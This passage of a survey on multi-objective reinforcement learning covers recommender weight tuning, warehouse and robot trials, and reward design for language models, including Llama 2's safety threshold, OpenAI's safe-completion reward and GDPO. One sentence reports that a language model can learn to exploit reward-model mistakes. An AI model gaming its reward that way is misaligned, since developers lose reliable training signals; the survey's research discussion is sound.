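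Even with these measures, retention was too noisy to use directly. The confidence interval for its improvement reached as high as 300%, which no change to a feed could plausibly achieve. The team instead trained on a substitute built from past A/B tests and designed to track the long-term target while detecting smaller changes.

Two 14-day live tests followed on short-video platforms with more than 160 million monthly users each. The production weights used for comparison came from a search for the best correlation with retention, followed by several rounds of manual tuning. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the change.

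| Metric | Platform A, 6.4 million users | Platform B, 10 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | −0.05% to +0.07% | +0.01% to +0.25% |
| Time on platform | −0.07% to +0.34% | +0.08% to +1.14% |
| Heavy users | +0.07% to +0.30% | −0.07% to +0.51% |
| Substitute target | +0.04% to +0.27% | +0.03% to +0.51% |

The substitute improved on both platforms, but retention clearly improved only on platform B. Platform A used one set of weights for everyone, while platform B used different weights for different feeds. This may explain the difference in retention, but so might other differences between the platforms. The results support using the method instead of manual tuning, but they are weaker evidence that the substitute captures what the company ultimately wants.

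Other companies have used reinforcement learning to choose weights for each user, a task known as multi-task fusion. *SaFRO* (2026) describes an industry shift from searching for good weights to using policies that set them according to long-term engagement. *UnifiedRL* (2024) stresses that such a policy counts rewards over a whole session, so a video can earn credit for keeping a user interested in the next one.

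*EnhancedRL* (2024) reports full deployment in a short-video channel of Tencent News, where "valid consumption" rose 3.84% and time spent rose 0.58% over an earlier reinforcement-learning system. *xMTF* (2025) drops the fixed formula for combining predictions and reports a 0.833% gain in daily watch time in a live test. Its model keeps learning while in use, receiving new data whenever a user ends a session. All of these systems still produce one final score for each video.

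### Changing the balance without retraining

Pinterest has published the most detailed recent account of a system whose balance between objectives its staff can adjust. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sets ranking weights for Homefeed, Pinterest's main page of images and videos (called Pins). For each request, the agent picks one of seven weights for predicted saves and one of seven for predicted views of related Pins, giving 49 combinations. All other weights stay fixed.

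A neural network estimates two values for each combination: the chance that the user saves at least one Pin ($Q_{\text{save}}$) and the chance that they see at least one related Pin ($Q_{\text{rel}}$). The system then chooses the combination with the highest

$$\alpha\, Q_{\text{rel}} + (1-\alpha)\, Q_{\text{save}}.$$

Suppose one combination offers a 4% chance of a save and a 20% chance of a related view, and another offers 3% and 24%. The first scores higher when $\alpha$ is below 0.2, and the second scores higher above that. Staff can change $\alpha$ in a configuration file without retraining the network, because its estimates remain valid. Pinterest runs this system in production.

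Zhou and colleagues trained the network on 14 days of logs in which up to 1.25% of requests had random weights. They then used seven more days of logs to evaluate 25 settings of $\alpha$. For each setting, they averaged the results of the requests whose random weights matched the policy's choice, which should be about one in 49. This gave an estimated Pareto front, from which they chose three settings to test live for two weeks, each on 1% of Homefeed traffic.

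| α | Saves, estimated | Saves, live | Related views, estimated | Related views, live | Successful sessions, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | +2.77% | +2.26% | −0.30% | −0.21% | −0.09% |
| 0.21 | +1.46% | +1.35% | +0.41% | −0.04% | −0.02% |
| 0.24 | +0.31% | +0.66% | +1.18% | +0.30% | +0.13% |

Raising $\alpha$ shifted the results in the intended direction. At $\alpha = 0.24$, both objectives improved over the existing fixed weights. Successful sessions (those with at least one key positive action) also rose.

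Zhou and colleagues report correlations between estimated and live results of 0.999 for saves and 0.986 for related views. Each correlation rests on only three points, and at 0.21 the estimate for related views had the wrong sign. In another test, they used different values of $\alpha$ for different groups of users. For the least active group, the balanced setting was estimated to raise saves by 3.12%, but saves fell by 1.42% in the live test. The correlation for that group was still 0.929, because correlation measures only whether the estimates rise and fall with the live results. The estimated front is therefore a good guide to which way a change of $\alpha$ will move the metrics, but Pinterest still needs live tests to learn whether users will save more or less than before.

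To check whether personalisation caused the gains, a further test used fixed weights set to the averages the agent had chosen. These changed saves by −0.24% and related views by +0.07%, compared with +0.12% and +0.21% for the agent. The agent's advantage therefore seems to come from adapting to each request.

When LinkedIn returned to notifications, it made the system adjustable in a different way. *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (Ocejo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the reward as a vector throughout and uses a decision transformer, a network that learns from logs which action tends to accompany a given future return. At run time, the operator sets target returns, and the network chooses accordingly whether to send a push notification, update the app's icon or do nothing.

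The network could perform poorly if given an unrealistic target, so it also learns the normal range of future returns for each objective in the current state. An operator might request the 70th percentile of future clicks, the level that actual returns would stay below 70% of the time. The network learns these percentiles through training that penalises errors unequally. For the 70th percentile, the penalty is 0.7 for each unit the estimate is too low and 0.3 for each unit it is too high.

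With this control, the operator requests a level of each objective instead of setting weights that trade one off against another. In live tests, raising the requested percentile for clicks raised the click-through rate. But the network predicts each objective's percentiles separately, so an operator could ask for a combination that no policy can deliver.

Compared with a conservative Q-learning system, the new system increased sessions by 0.72% and sent 1.68% fewer notifications, with no significant change in click-through rate. Ocejo and colleagues also report gains from three successive improvements, which add up exactly to the overall figures for sessions and notifications. The overall figures may therefore be totals from several week-long tests, each on 2% of users, rather than results from one direct comparison.

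It is also hard to tell how much of the gain came from keeping the objectives separate, because the new network used far more information about each user, which the old system could not handle without becoming unstable. Conservative Q-learning could also produce policies that behaved very differently from one another when trained repeatedly on the same data. This casts some doubt on LinkedIn's 2022 test of reward designs, which compared only one policy of each kind, although offline estimates for more policies agreed with its result.

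### Planning ahead and keeping objectives separate

The deployed systems differ in whether they plan over a sequence of decisions and whether they keep their objectives separate, and all four combinations occur.

| System | Plans over a sequence? | Objectives in the running system |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn notifications, 2022 | Yes | Merged in the reward |
| ShareChat ads, 2024 | No | Merged in the reward |
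| ShareChat ranking weights, 2024 | No | Combined to serve one target |
| Tencent News videos, 2024 | Yes | Combined in one score |
| LinkedIn notifications, 2025 | Yes | Separate and adjustable |
| Pinterest Homefeed, 2026 | No | Separate and adjustable |

The 2025 LinkedIn system comes closest to full MORL, because it learns from a sequence of reward vectors and doesn't fix the trade-off between objectives until it runs. Pinterest's system also keeps its objectives separate, but it is a contextual bandit, so it picks the best action for the current request and ignores effects on later ones. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out future engagement and retention, and that a single $\alpha$ can't balance three or more objectives.

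One-step systems can still respond to the past. ShareChat's ad policy took into account how many ads the user had just seen, and it learned to alternate between heavier and lighter batches. But it did not account for how its choices would affect the user's later behaviour, except through short-term signals in its satisfaction score.

Its treatment of inactive users shows the risk. The policy showed fewer ads to users with higher fatigue scores, except those with the highest scores, who got more. Sagtani and colleagues explain that these users were likely to leave anyway and that fewer ads would hardly have improved their satisfaction, so the policy favoured the advertising reward. That is a reasonable way to maximise the merged score, but it may also drive away users who could have been persuaded to stay, and a two-week average across all users would probably not reveal this loss. A planning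 agent could in principle account for it. ShareChat could also have tracked satisfaction separately for this group and set a minimum level.

At Pinterest and LinkedIn, staff set the balance between objectives according to business priorities, sometimes differently for different groups of users. Users cannot set it themselves, although Pinterest's network could in principle accept a different $\alpha$ from each of them.

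## Warehouse simulation and robot hardware

Researchers working on warehouses and robots often start in simulation, because a bad policy can overload a workstation or make a robot fall or damage itself. These mistakes are harder to contain than those of a new ranking policy, which a company can try on 1% of its traffic and withdraw if the results are poor. Some of the warehouse and robot research has not moved beyond simulation.

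*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers* (Sengupta, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent trained to decide which storage containers people and robots should empty. The team, from Amazon and the University of Pennsylvania, obtained all of its results in a simulator and reports no trial in a working warehouse.

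### Which container goes where

The warehouse stores items in containers called totes, which come in two sizes. As workers pick items for orders, many totes become partly empty. Consolidation moves the remaining items from a "source" tote into one or more "destination" totes, and each emptied source tote frees space for new stock.

People and robots consolidate items at separate stations. In the model, people can safely handle any item, but robots can handle only some. Using people for consolidation also leaves less capacity for their other work.

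The agent goes through the storage slots one at a time. It can leave a tote where it is or send it to a human or robot station to serve as either a source or a destination. It observes the number of items in the tote, their estimated volume and how many are due for picking that day, along with the queues at the stations and the number of larger totes on the floor.

The goal is to empty as many totes per hour as possible, subject to four limits. The number of larger totes on the floor, the queues at the human stations, and the queues at the robot stations must each stay below a maximum. The ratio of source to destination totes at the stations must stay above a minimum, because using too many destination totes means more swapping.

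### A learner and a regulator

To handle the limits, Sengupta and colleagues use a standard tool of constrained reinforcement learning, the Lagrangian. It adds the slack on each limit to the main objective, with a weight $\lambda_i$ for each:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \boldsymbol{\lambda}) = V_0^{\pi} + \sum_{i=1}^{4} \lambda_i\,\big(\alpha_i - V_i^{\pi}\big)$$

Here $V_0^{\pi}$ is the throughput of policy $\pi$, $\alpha_i$ is the $i$-th limit and $V_i^{\pi}$ is the quantity it restricts, such as the length of a queue. The slack $\alpha_i - V_i^{\pi}$ is negative when the policy breaks the limit. The ratio has a minimum instead of a maximum, so its slack is $V_i^{\pi} - \alpha_i$.

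Two players then compete over this score. The learner picks the policy that maximises it for the current weights, which is an ordinary single-objective problem. The regulator changes the weights to minimise the score, keeping them non-negative and their sum within a fixed cap. It lowers the score by raising the weight on a broken limit, which increases the learner's penalty for breaking that limit in the next round.

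Suppose the learner can choose between two policies, and only the queue limits matter.

| Policy | Totes emptied per hour | Human queue (limit 100) | Robot queue (limit 150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 60 | 120 | 90 |
| Careful | 52 | 95 | 110 |

With weights of 0.3 for the human queue and 0.2 for the robot queue, the fast policy scores $60 + 0.3 \times (-20) + 0.2 \times 60 = 66$, and the careful policy scores $52 + 0.3 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 40 = 61.5$. The learner picks the fast policy, which breaks the limit on the human queue.

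The regulator now subtracts a small multiple of each slack from the corresponding weight. With a multiple of 0.01, the human weight rises from 0.3 to 0.5. The robot weight would fall to −0.4, so the regulator sets it to zero. The fast policy then scores 50 and the careful one 54.5, so the learner switches to the careful policy.

The careful policy keeps the human queue 5 below its limit, so the human weight falls by 0.05 per round. After four rounds the weight is back at 0.3, and the fast policy wins again by 54 to 53.5. The cycle then repeats, with one fast round for every four careful ones. The average human queue is $(120 + 4 \times 95)/5 = 100$, exactly the limit.

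In the real study, the learner trains a deep Q-network in each round. A round consists of 30 episodes of ten simulated days, with one decision per simulated minute, for a total of 432,000 decisions. The theory guarantees that the averages of the policies and of the weights together approach an equilibrium of the game. The regulator's part of the error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it can take four times as many rounds.

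This procedure automates the weight-tuning that Hayes and colleagues criticise. Managers set limits, which are probably easier for them to state than how many totes per hour a shorter queue is worth. But the trained network has learned a single combined value for each action, so to change a limit, managers would have to train again or find a suitable policy among those already saved.

*gTLO* (Dornheim, 2022) lets the user change the limits after training, because its single network takes minimum thresholds as inputs. The agent maximises the last objective once the others meet their thresholds. Dornheim tested this on Deep Sea Treasure and on controlling the force that holds a metal sheet during deep drawing, a forming process. It might not suit the warehouse, because it builds on a thresholding method that assumes the rewards with thresholds arrive only at the end of an episode, whereas queues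 build up throughout.

### Limits that hold only on average

The equilibrium guarantee applies to the mixture of policies from all rounds, and a mixture can satisfy limits that every policy in it breaks. Suppose both queues have a limit of 100. One policy produces a human queue of 140 and a robot queue of 60, and another does the reverse. Using each policy half the time gives an average of 100 for both queues, but one kind of station is always overloaded. Sengupta and colleagues call this error cancellation. Their own example is an agent that should stay in a safe middle region but alternates between dangers on the left and right.

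A warehouse therefore needs a single policy that meets all the limits. The team evaluated the policy from each round separately and found some that did. Such policies appeared consistently across 20 random seeds, although the theory doesn't guarantee them.

The paper's appendix describes a more principled way to choose a policy. This method replaces the separate slacks with the size of the worst violation, or zero if there is none, so a policy gets no credit for staying well below a limit. It then picks the policy with the highest estimated score under the average weight. Sengupta and colleagues prove that this policy's score is close to the equilibrium value, but they don't report any experiments with the method.

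The proof allows an error equal to the average weight times the difference between the policies' average violation and the mixture's violation. In the example with two queues, each policy exceeds a limit by 40 and the mixture exceeds none, so the allowed error is 40 times the average weight. The guarantee is therefore weakest when the policies' violations cancel out most in the mixture. Sengupta and colleagues expect the error to be smaller in practice than in the worst case. A policy with a good score could still exceed a limit slightly if its throughput makes up for the violation.

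The queue limits apply to totals over a whole ten-day episode, so a policy can meet them while overloading a station for several hours. A manager who needs a firm hourly cap would have to add it separately. Sengupta and colleagues suggest training with stricter limits than the real ones, which gives some protection but does not guarantee that queues stay within the real limits in any particular hour.

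### A third of the throughput

The table compares one policy that met all four limits with two baselines, one that acted at random and one trained only for throughput. The last four rows show the slack, which is negative where a policy broke a limit.

| Measure | Policy meeting all limits | Random actions | Throughput only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totes emptied per hour | 20.52 | 9.19 | 61.81 |
| Slack on larger totes | 362.62 | 359.15 | 370.62 |
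| Slack on source-to-destination ratio | 10.81 | 0.49 | −0.37 |
| Slack at human stations | 83.21 | −32.99 | −563.23 |
| Slack at robot stations | 258.23 | 571.01 | 743.68 |

The policy trained only for throughput relied heavily on people and left the robot stations with plenty of spare capacity. The policy that met the limits had much shorter human queues and longer robot queues, which is what managers would want from a method that assigns work to both.

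It emptied more than twice as many totes as random actions, but only a third as many as the throughput-only policy. Part of that shortfall is unavoidable because the throughput-only policy greatly exceeded the human stations' capacity. How much is unknown because nobody calculated the best throughput possible within the limits.

The baselines are also weak. Sengupta and colleagues say they expect simple rules and single-objective methods to struggle with so many trade-offs, but the comparison includes no hand-written rule, weighted sum with tuned weights, or method that a warehouse already uses. Beating random actions shows that the agent learned something useful, but not that a warehouse should switch to it.

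Only two of the four limits seem to have mattered much. The weights on the larger-tote and robot-capacity limits stayed near zero during training, and even random actions met both easily. The weights on the other two limits oscillated, much as in the two-policy example.

Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator leaves out physical details. It approximates a robot's chance of emptying a tote as one divided by the number of items, so a tote with ten items has a 10% chance whether it contains books or plastic bags. They note that real robots have trouble with deformable and reflective products. New stock arrives and orders go out only at the end of each simulated day, whereas in a real warehouse both happen during consolidation. A policy could do well in the simulator by exploiting either simplification.

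### Learning on a real arm in 2020

*A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes how a DeepMind team trained a Sawyer robot arm to insert a cylindrical peg into a hole. Training on the arm itself avoided the gap between simulation and reality. One reward was for positioning and inserting the peg, and the other penalised forces on the wrist.

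The researchers wanted to express how much each objective matters regardless of its units, which a weighted sum doesn't allow.

Their method, MO-MPO, estimates the value of actions separately for each objective. For objective $k$, it then makes the better actions more likely than they were under the old policy:

$$q_k(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\big(Q_k(s,a)/\eta_k\big)$$

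The temperature $\eta_k$ controls how strongly objective $k$ changes the probabilities. The engineer sets a budget $\epsilon_k$ for how far each objective may move the policy, and the algorithm finds the temperature that fits this budget. The budget limits the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Finally, the algorithm trains one new policy to match all the $q_k$ as closely as possible.

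Suppose the old policy chooses equally between two actions, which one objective values at 1 and 0. A budget of about 0.11 gives a temperature of 1 and new probabilities of 73% and 27%. Multiplying that objective's rewards by 20 changes the values to 20 and 0, but the temperature also rises to 20, so the probabilities stay the same. In a weighted sum, the same change would make the objective count 20 times as much.

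Each attempt on the Sawyer arm lasted up to 30 seconds and began with the peg at a random position in a space 8 cm across. To protect the hardware, an attempt ended early if the force exceeded 15 newtons sideways or 5 newtons vertically. Abdolmaleki and colleagues gave insertion a budget of 0.1 and force a budget of 0.05. For comparison, they trained two policies with weighted sums, one with weights of 0.95 and 0.05 and the other with weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

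Early in training, the weighted-sum policies concentrated on one objective and neglected the other. The MO-MPO policy improved on both objectives throughout training. It matched the better of the two weighted-sum policies on insertion and was similarly competitive on force.

This result comes from real hardware, but it rests on three training runs, one per setting. Another pair of weights might have done better, but the method is meant to avoid having to search for weights on a physical arm. The objectives stayed separate during learning, but the finished policy had a fixed balance between them, so getting a gentler arm would have meant training again with different budgets. Abdolmaleki and colleagues suggested future work that would make the budgets an input to the policy.

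### Tuning a biped after training

Later robots took the balance between objectives as an input. *AMOR* (Alegre, Serifi and colleagues, 2025), written by a team mostly from Disney Research, trained a preference-conditioned policy for a two-legged robot with 20 degrees of freedom. The robot imitated recorded human movements such as dancing, with seven objectives that included upper- and lower-body positions, velocity and smoothness.

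Training took about five days in simulation. An engineer could then change the weights while the physical robot was moving.

In the first hardware test, the robot performed a dance. With equal weights, its joints jittered much more than the simulated ones. Raising the weight on smoothness reduced the jitter and brought the measured movements closer to the simulation. The weights that looked adequate in simulation were therefore not the best ones for the real robot, and the engineers could learn this only by testing on it.

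The second was a double pirouette, which needed a high weight on velocity at the start to build up enough spin and a high weight on smoothness at the end to come out of it. Tuning the weights on the robot took about a day. Retraining for each of ten sets of weights, one after another, would have taken 50 days.

Alegre and colleagues say the best existing controller with fixed weights could not perform the pirouette. Their evidence is joint measurements and video, which show that the robot could do it but not how reliably. They also trained a second network to choose the weights automatically. In simulation, this reduced the average joint error from 10.02 degrees with equal weights to 9.55 degrees.

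### Four settings on a robot dog

In *PROMO*, Mousa, Rachman and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed measurements from these trials of how changing the weights affects a real robot. They used a Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot, with three objectives: following commands (tracking), keeping the body stable and saving energy.

Walking robots usually need many other rewards, such as for lifting their feet long enough or using all four legs evenly. Mousa and colleagues kept these at fixed weights, because an operator has no reason to trade them off. In simulation, the robot fell in 6% of difficult runs with this design, and in up to 21.8% with alternatives that removed these rewards or treated them differently.

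They trained one policy on 4,096 simulated robots with varied friction and body mass, then ran it on the Go2 without further training. They tested each combination of four preferences and three command types five times. The table shows the averages when the robot received the same recorded commands under every preference. Lower is better in every column.

| Preference | Position error (m) | Velocity error (m/s) | Energy (J/m) | Peak tilt (rad) |
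|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.534 | 0.444 | 124.6 | 0.196 |
| Tracking | 0.405 | 0.493 | 169.6 | 0.281 |
| Stability | 0.538 | 0.428 | 132.4 | 0.158 |
| Efficiency | 0.624 | 0.444 | 102.3 | 0.187 |

Compared with the balanced setting, the tracking preference cut position error by 24%, the stability preference cut tilt by 19% and the efficiency preference cut energy use by 18%. Each preference also gave the best result on its own measure. However, the tracking preference increased energy use by 36%.

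The paper's headline improvements are larger, at 38.7%, 59.0% and 30.4%, but the smaller figures are safer to rely on. The headline figures come from separate slow and fast tests, which used different routes and speeds and did not match the commands as closely.

On the real robot, the tracking preference didn't improve the most direct measure of its own objective. During training, the robot earned its tracking reward for matching the commanded velocity and turning rate, not for reaching the right position. Yet velocity error was higher with the tracking preference than with the balanced setting in all three types of test, by 72% in the fast one. Mousa and colleagues suggest that more aggressive corrections reduce the accumulated drift in position. That is plausible, and an operator may well care more about position. In the fast test, though, the stability preference had a lower position error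 than the tracking preference.

Mousa and colleagues describe their work as the first demonstration of "semantic" preference-conditioned MORL on a real robot, meaning that the weights stand for a few goals an operator would recognise. The claim depends on the word "semantic", because Alegre and colleagues had already changed the weights on a physical biped in AMOR, which the paper does not cite. Mousa and colleagues acknowledge that five trials per condition do not establish statistical significance. They also kept the preference fixed during each run, so the tests don't show whether the Go2 stays upright when someone changes it mid-stride.

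### Letting the robot choose

An operator can't always change the weights by hand fast enough. In *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Namura, Hiromoto and colleagues at Fujitsu used a second network to change them. They put a flat board on a Go2's back, stacked loose boxes on it and sent the robot over slopes and steps. Moving quickly can topple the boxes, but moving too cautiously can leave the robot unable to climb.

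The researchers first trained a preference-conditioned policy with two groups of rewards, one for movement and one for the boxes. They then froze it and trained a "weight adjuster" to change the balance between the two groups as conditions changed. The adjuster updates the reward weights less often than the robot moves its legs, and a penalty discourages abrupt changes. The simulator measures where the boxes are, but the real robot has no sensor for this, so the adjuster must rely on the robot's own motion and joint readings.

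Across eight real-world tasks, the robot succeeded 85% of the time on average, compared with 67.5% with a similar controller trained on one merged reward. Some tasks used box arrangements the robot had not seen in training, such as a stack of three instead of two.

The difference may not come entirely from adjustable weights. The multi-objective policy was trained on 16,384 simulated robots, twice as many as the comparison controller, followed by additional training for the adjuster. Namura and colleagues explain that the policy needed the extra robots to cover the range of preferences. In training, dropping a box ended the episode for the comparison controller but only brought a penalty for the multi-objective policy.

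The policy that moves the legs keeps the objectives separate, but the adjuster above it learns from a single reward. That reward combines following velocity commands and keeping the boxes in place, in a fixed balance that the designers chose.

### Crossing from simulation to a machine

| Trial | Where the policy learned | Who sets the balance on the machine | Evidence from hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
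| Sawyer arm, 2020 | On the arm | Nobody; engineers fixed it before training | Learning curves for three policies |
| Disney biped, 2025 | Simulation | An engineer | Joint measurements and video |
| Go2 with three objectives, 2026 | Simulation | An operator | 60 measured trials |
| Go2 carrying boxes, 2026 | Simulation | A second network | Success rates on eight tasks |

The three later policies all worked on a physical robot without further training, so a preference-conditioned policy can transfer from simulation to hardware. The biped trial is the best evidence for keeping the weights adjustable, because it compares the simulated and real joints directly, and an engineer used the weights to reduce the difference. Even a team that wants one fixed behaviour can use adjustable weights to find it on the physical robot.

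The box-carrying robot's adjuster also learned in simulation when to favour the boxes over speed. If real boxes slide more easily than simulated ones, the adjuster may choose the wrong balance, and no engineer is there to correct it. Namura and colleagues varied the boxes' size, mass and friction during training to reduce this risk.

It is less clear how much of the simulated range of trade-offs carries over to a real robot. Mousa and colleagues tested 100 preferences in simulation, 67 of which gave results that no other dominated, but they tested only four on the Go2. They also scored the simulated runs by reward and the real ones by physical quantities such as joules per metre, so the two sets of results can't be compared point by point.

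## Language models trained on several rewards

The Go2's operator could choose among preferences after training. Developers of language models also train with several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and brevity. But in the production training they have documented, they set the balance between these rewards themselves, usually by merging them before the model learns from them.

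A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the model is the policy. The reward usually arrives once, when the reply is complete. It can come from a program that checks the answer or from a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between replies.

### Llama 2's safety threshold

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its openly released chat models, describes two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Meta used separate models because the two goals sometimes conflict, which makes it hard for one model to judge both. Each model did better on its own goal, though not by much. On Meta's helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model matched people's choices 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. On the safety comparisons, the safety model matched them 64.5%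 of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%.

The engineers then used one of the two scores as the reward. With $R_s$ for safety and $R_h$ for helpfulness, both between 0 and 1, the rule is

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose an untagged prompt gets two replies. Reply A scores 0.90 for helpfulness and 0.10 for safety, and reply B scores 0.60 and 0.40. A's safety score is below the threshold, so its reward is that score, 0.10. B's safety score is above the threshold, so its reward is its helpfulness score, 0.60. Meta's engineers then stretched and rescaled these rewards, which doesn't change their order, and subtracted a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

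If A's safety score rose to 0.16, its reward would jump from 0.10 to 0.90, above B's. A weighted sum cannot produce this jump, because the weight on safety would have to be 1 below the threshold and 0 above it. The rule is therefore a non-linear scalarisation.

It can also give a lower reward to a reply that is better on both objectives. A reply with 0.05 for helpfulness and 0.14 for safety receives 0.14, but one with 0.06 and 0.16 receives only 0.06. This probably did little harm, since both rewards are low.

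The threshold's misses matter more than its false alarms. On Meta's safety tests, it caught 55% of unsafe replies, and 89% of the replies it flagged were unsafe. If it caught the same share on untagged prompts, the other 45% of unsafe replies would be rewarded for helpfulness alone. Tagging risky prompts reduces this problem because the safety score always determines the reward for those prompts.

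### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

Before GPT-5, OpenAI trained its models either to comply with a request or to refuse it, depending mainly on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a less binary approach, in which training is based on an assessment of the model's reply rather than the user's intent. OpenAI confirms in the GPT-5 system card that it used this approach in the released models.

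For each safety-related prompt, one reward model scores how well the reply follows the content policy, from 0 for a severe or definite violation to 1 for full compliance. Another scores helpfulness from 0 to 1. A reply can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives. The final reward is the product:

$$r = h \times s.$$

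Suppose a user asks for technical details that could serve either a fireworks display or a bomb, and the model produces four replies.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Product | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| General advice and safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| General advice with a few risky details | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

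Under the product, the full instructions score zero, however helpful they are. With a weighted sum, they would score almost as well as the bare refusal, and a weight of 0.53 on helpfulness would be enough to put them ahead. The product also scores the general advice much higher than the refusal, so training encourages useful answers that are also safe.

However, the product lets extra helpfulness make up for a mild violation, which is why the reply with a few risky details wins in this example. A strict constraint would rank it below every compliant reply. Yuan and colleagues say the aim is to maximise helpfulness while strictly following the policy, but the formula guarantees this only if the safety model penalises violations heavily enough.

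OpenAI's product and Meta's threshold both apply to each reply before averaging, so they follow ESR. ESR seems right for safety, since a harmless reply to one user does not undo a dangerous reply to another. It also makes training easy, because the developer scores the whole reply at once and does not have to split a non-linear utility into steps.

Yuan and colleagues compared the two approaches on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. In an experiment where only the safety training differed, the new approach made replies to ambiguous prompts safer, and safety on clearly benign or malicious prompts was similar. Among safe replies to malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Some of that rise comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal 1 point and a refusal with useful alternatives up to 3. The experiment compared the new approach with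 refusal training, so it doesn't show whether multiplying the scores works better than adding them.

The formula leaves two trade-offs undisclosed. The helpfulness model gives one score for direct and indirect help, and the weights for the two are unpublished. The formula applies only to safety-related prompts, so it doesn't show how much those prompts count in training compared with mathematics or programming.

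### Correctness, format and length

Developers often train reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, on questions whose answers a program can check. They add other rewards because a correct answer may still be unreadable or far too long.

*Magistral* (2025), Mistral AI's report on its reasoning model, describes training that scores replies on formatting, correctness, length and language consistency. A reply in the wrong format gets 0 and no further grading, while one in the right format gets 0.1 and goes on to the other checks. A correct answer in the wrong format therefore earns less than a wrong answer in the right format, unless later penalties cancel the 0.1.

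Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) describes an accuracy reward that depends on length. A correct answer loses nothing for length up to 25,600 tokens, while a wrong one loses points if it is shorter than 3,702, presumably to discourage giving up early. A reply without its end marker gets −0.5 instead of the usual accuracy score, and a reply with incorrect markers around its reasoning gets −1.0. A separate penalty discourages repeated phrases.

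Preference and safety rewards often come in a later stage. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a second round of reinforcement learning that makes the model more helpful and harmless while further improving its reasoning. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), since updated to cover R1, this round adds scores from reward models to the rule-based rewards for reasoning. DeepSeek avoided reward models in the earlier round because a language model can learn to exploit their mistakes.

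NVIDIA separated the stages further in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), training first on tasks with checkable answers, then on software engineering and finally on human preferences. Later training can undo some of what the model learned earlier, so the order and length of the stages affect the balance between objectives. No single weight represents that balance.

### What adding rewards can hide

Many developers train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same question and compares them. With several rewards, the usual approach is to add them up for each answer and then calculate the answer's advantage, which is how far its total is above or below the group's average:

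$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Dividing by the standard deviation discards information about how far apart the total rewards are. Suppose there are two answers and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If the first answer earns neither reward and the second earns one, the totals are 0 and 1, and the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second answer earns both, the totals are 0 and 2, but the standard deviation also doubles, so the advantages stay the same. Training therefore pushes the model as strongly toward an answer that satisfies one objective as toward an answer that satisfies both.

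*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes normalising each reward separately within the group and then adding the results. The answer that earns one reward still gets an advantage of 0.71, but the answer that earns both gets 0.71 twice, or 1.41. A final step rescales the advantages across the training batch so that they don't grow as developers add rewards.

Normalising each reward separately also gives more credit for rarer successes. Suppose one answer in a group of four earns only the first reward, two earn only the second, and the last earns nothing. GRPO gives the three rewarded answers the same advantage, 0.5. GDPO, before its final rescaling, gives 0.63 to the answer that earned the first reward and 0.37 to each of the two that earned the second.

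GDPO doesn't preserve every difference between answers. Liu and colleagues give an example with three answers, two earning only the first reward and one earning only the second. GRPO assigns zero to all three, while according to the paper GDPO assigns non-zero values. That is true for each reward separately, but with equal weights the values cancel when added, so GDPO's total is also zero for all three.

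### How much separate normalisation helped

Liu and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, tested the method on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. In the first experiment, models learned to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for correct format. Over five runs with the smallest model, GDPO raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. When they instead just left out the division by the standard deviation, the model produced no correctly formatted replies.

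Some of the gain in formatting may come simply from putting the rewards on the same scale. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so correctness could easily dominate the sum. Normalising each reward separately removes that difference, much as MO-MPO did for the Sawyer arm. A larger weight on format might have had part of the same effect.

The second experiment rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems and replies of at most 4,000 tokens. The table shows results on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

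| Model | Accuracy: before, GRPO, GDPO | Replies over the limit: before, GRPO, GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8%, 23.1%, 29.4% | 91.5%, 10.8%, 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4%, 50.2%, 53.1% | 85.6%, 2.1%, 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7%, 54.6%, 56.9% | 71.3%, 2.5%, 0.1% |

GDPO beat GRPO on both measures for all three models, by up to 6.3 percentage points of accuracy. Both methods made replies much shorter but left the models less accurate than before training. GRPO was slightly more accurate on some easier tests, so the paper's claim that GDPO consistently outperforms it is too strong.

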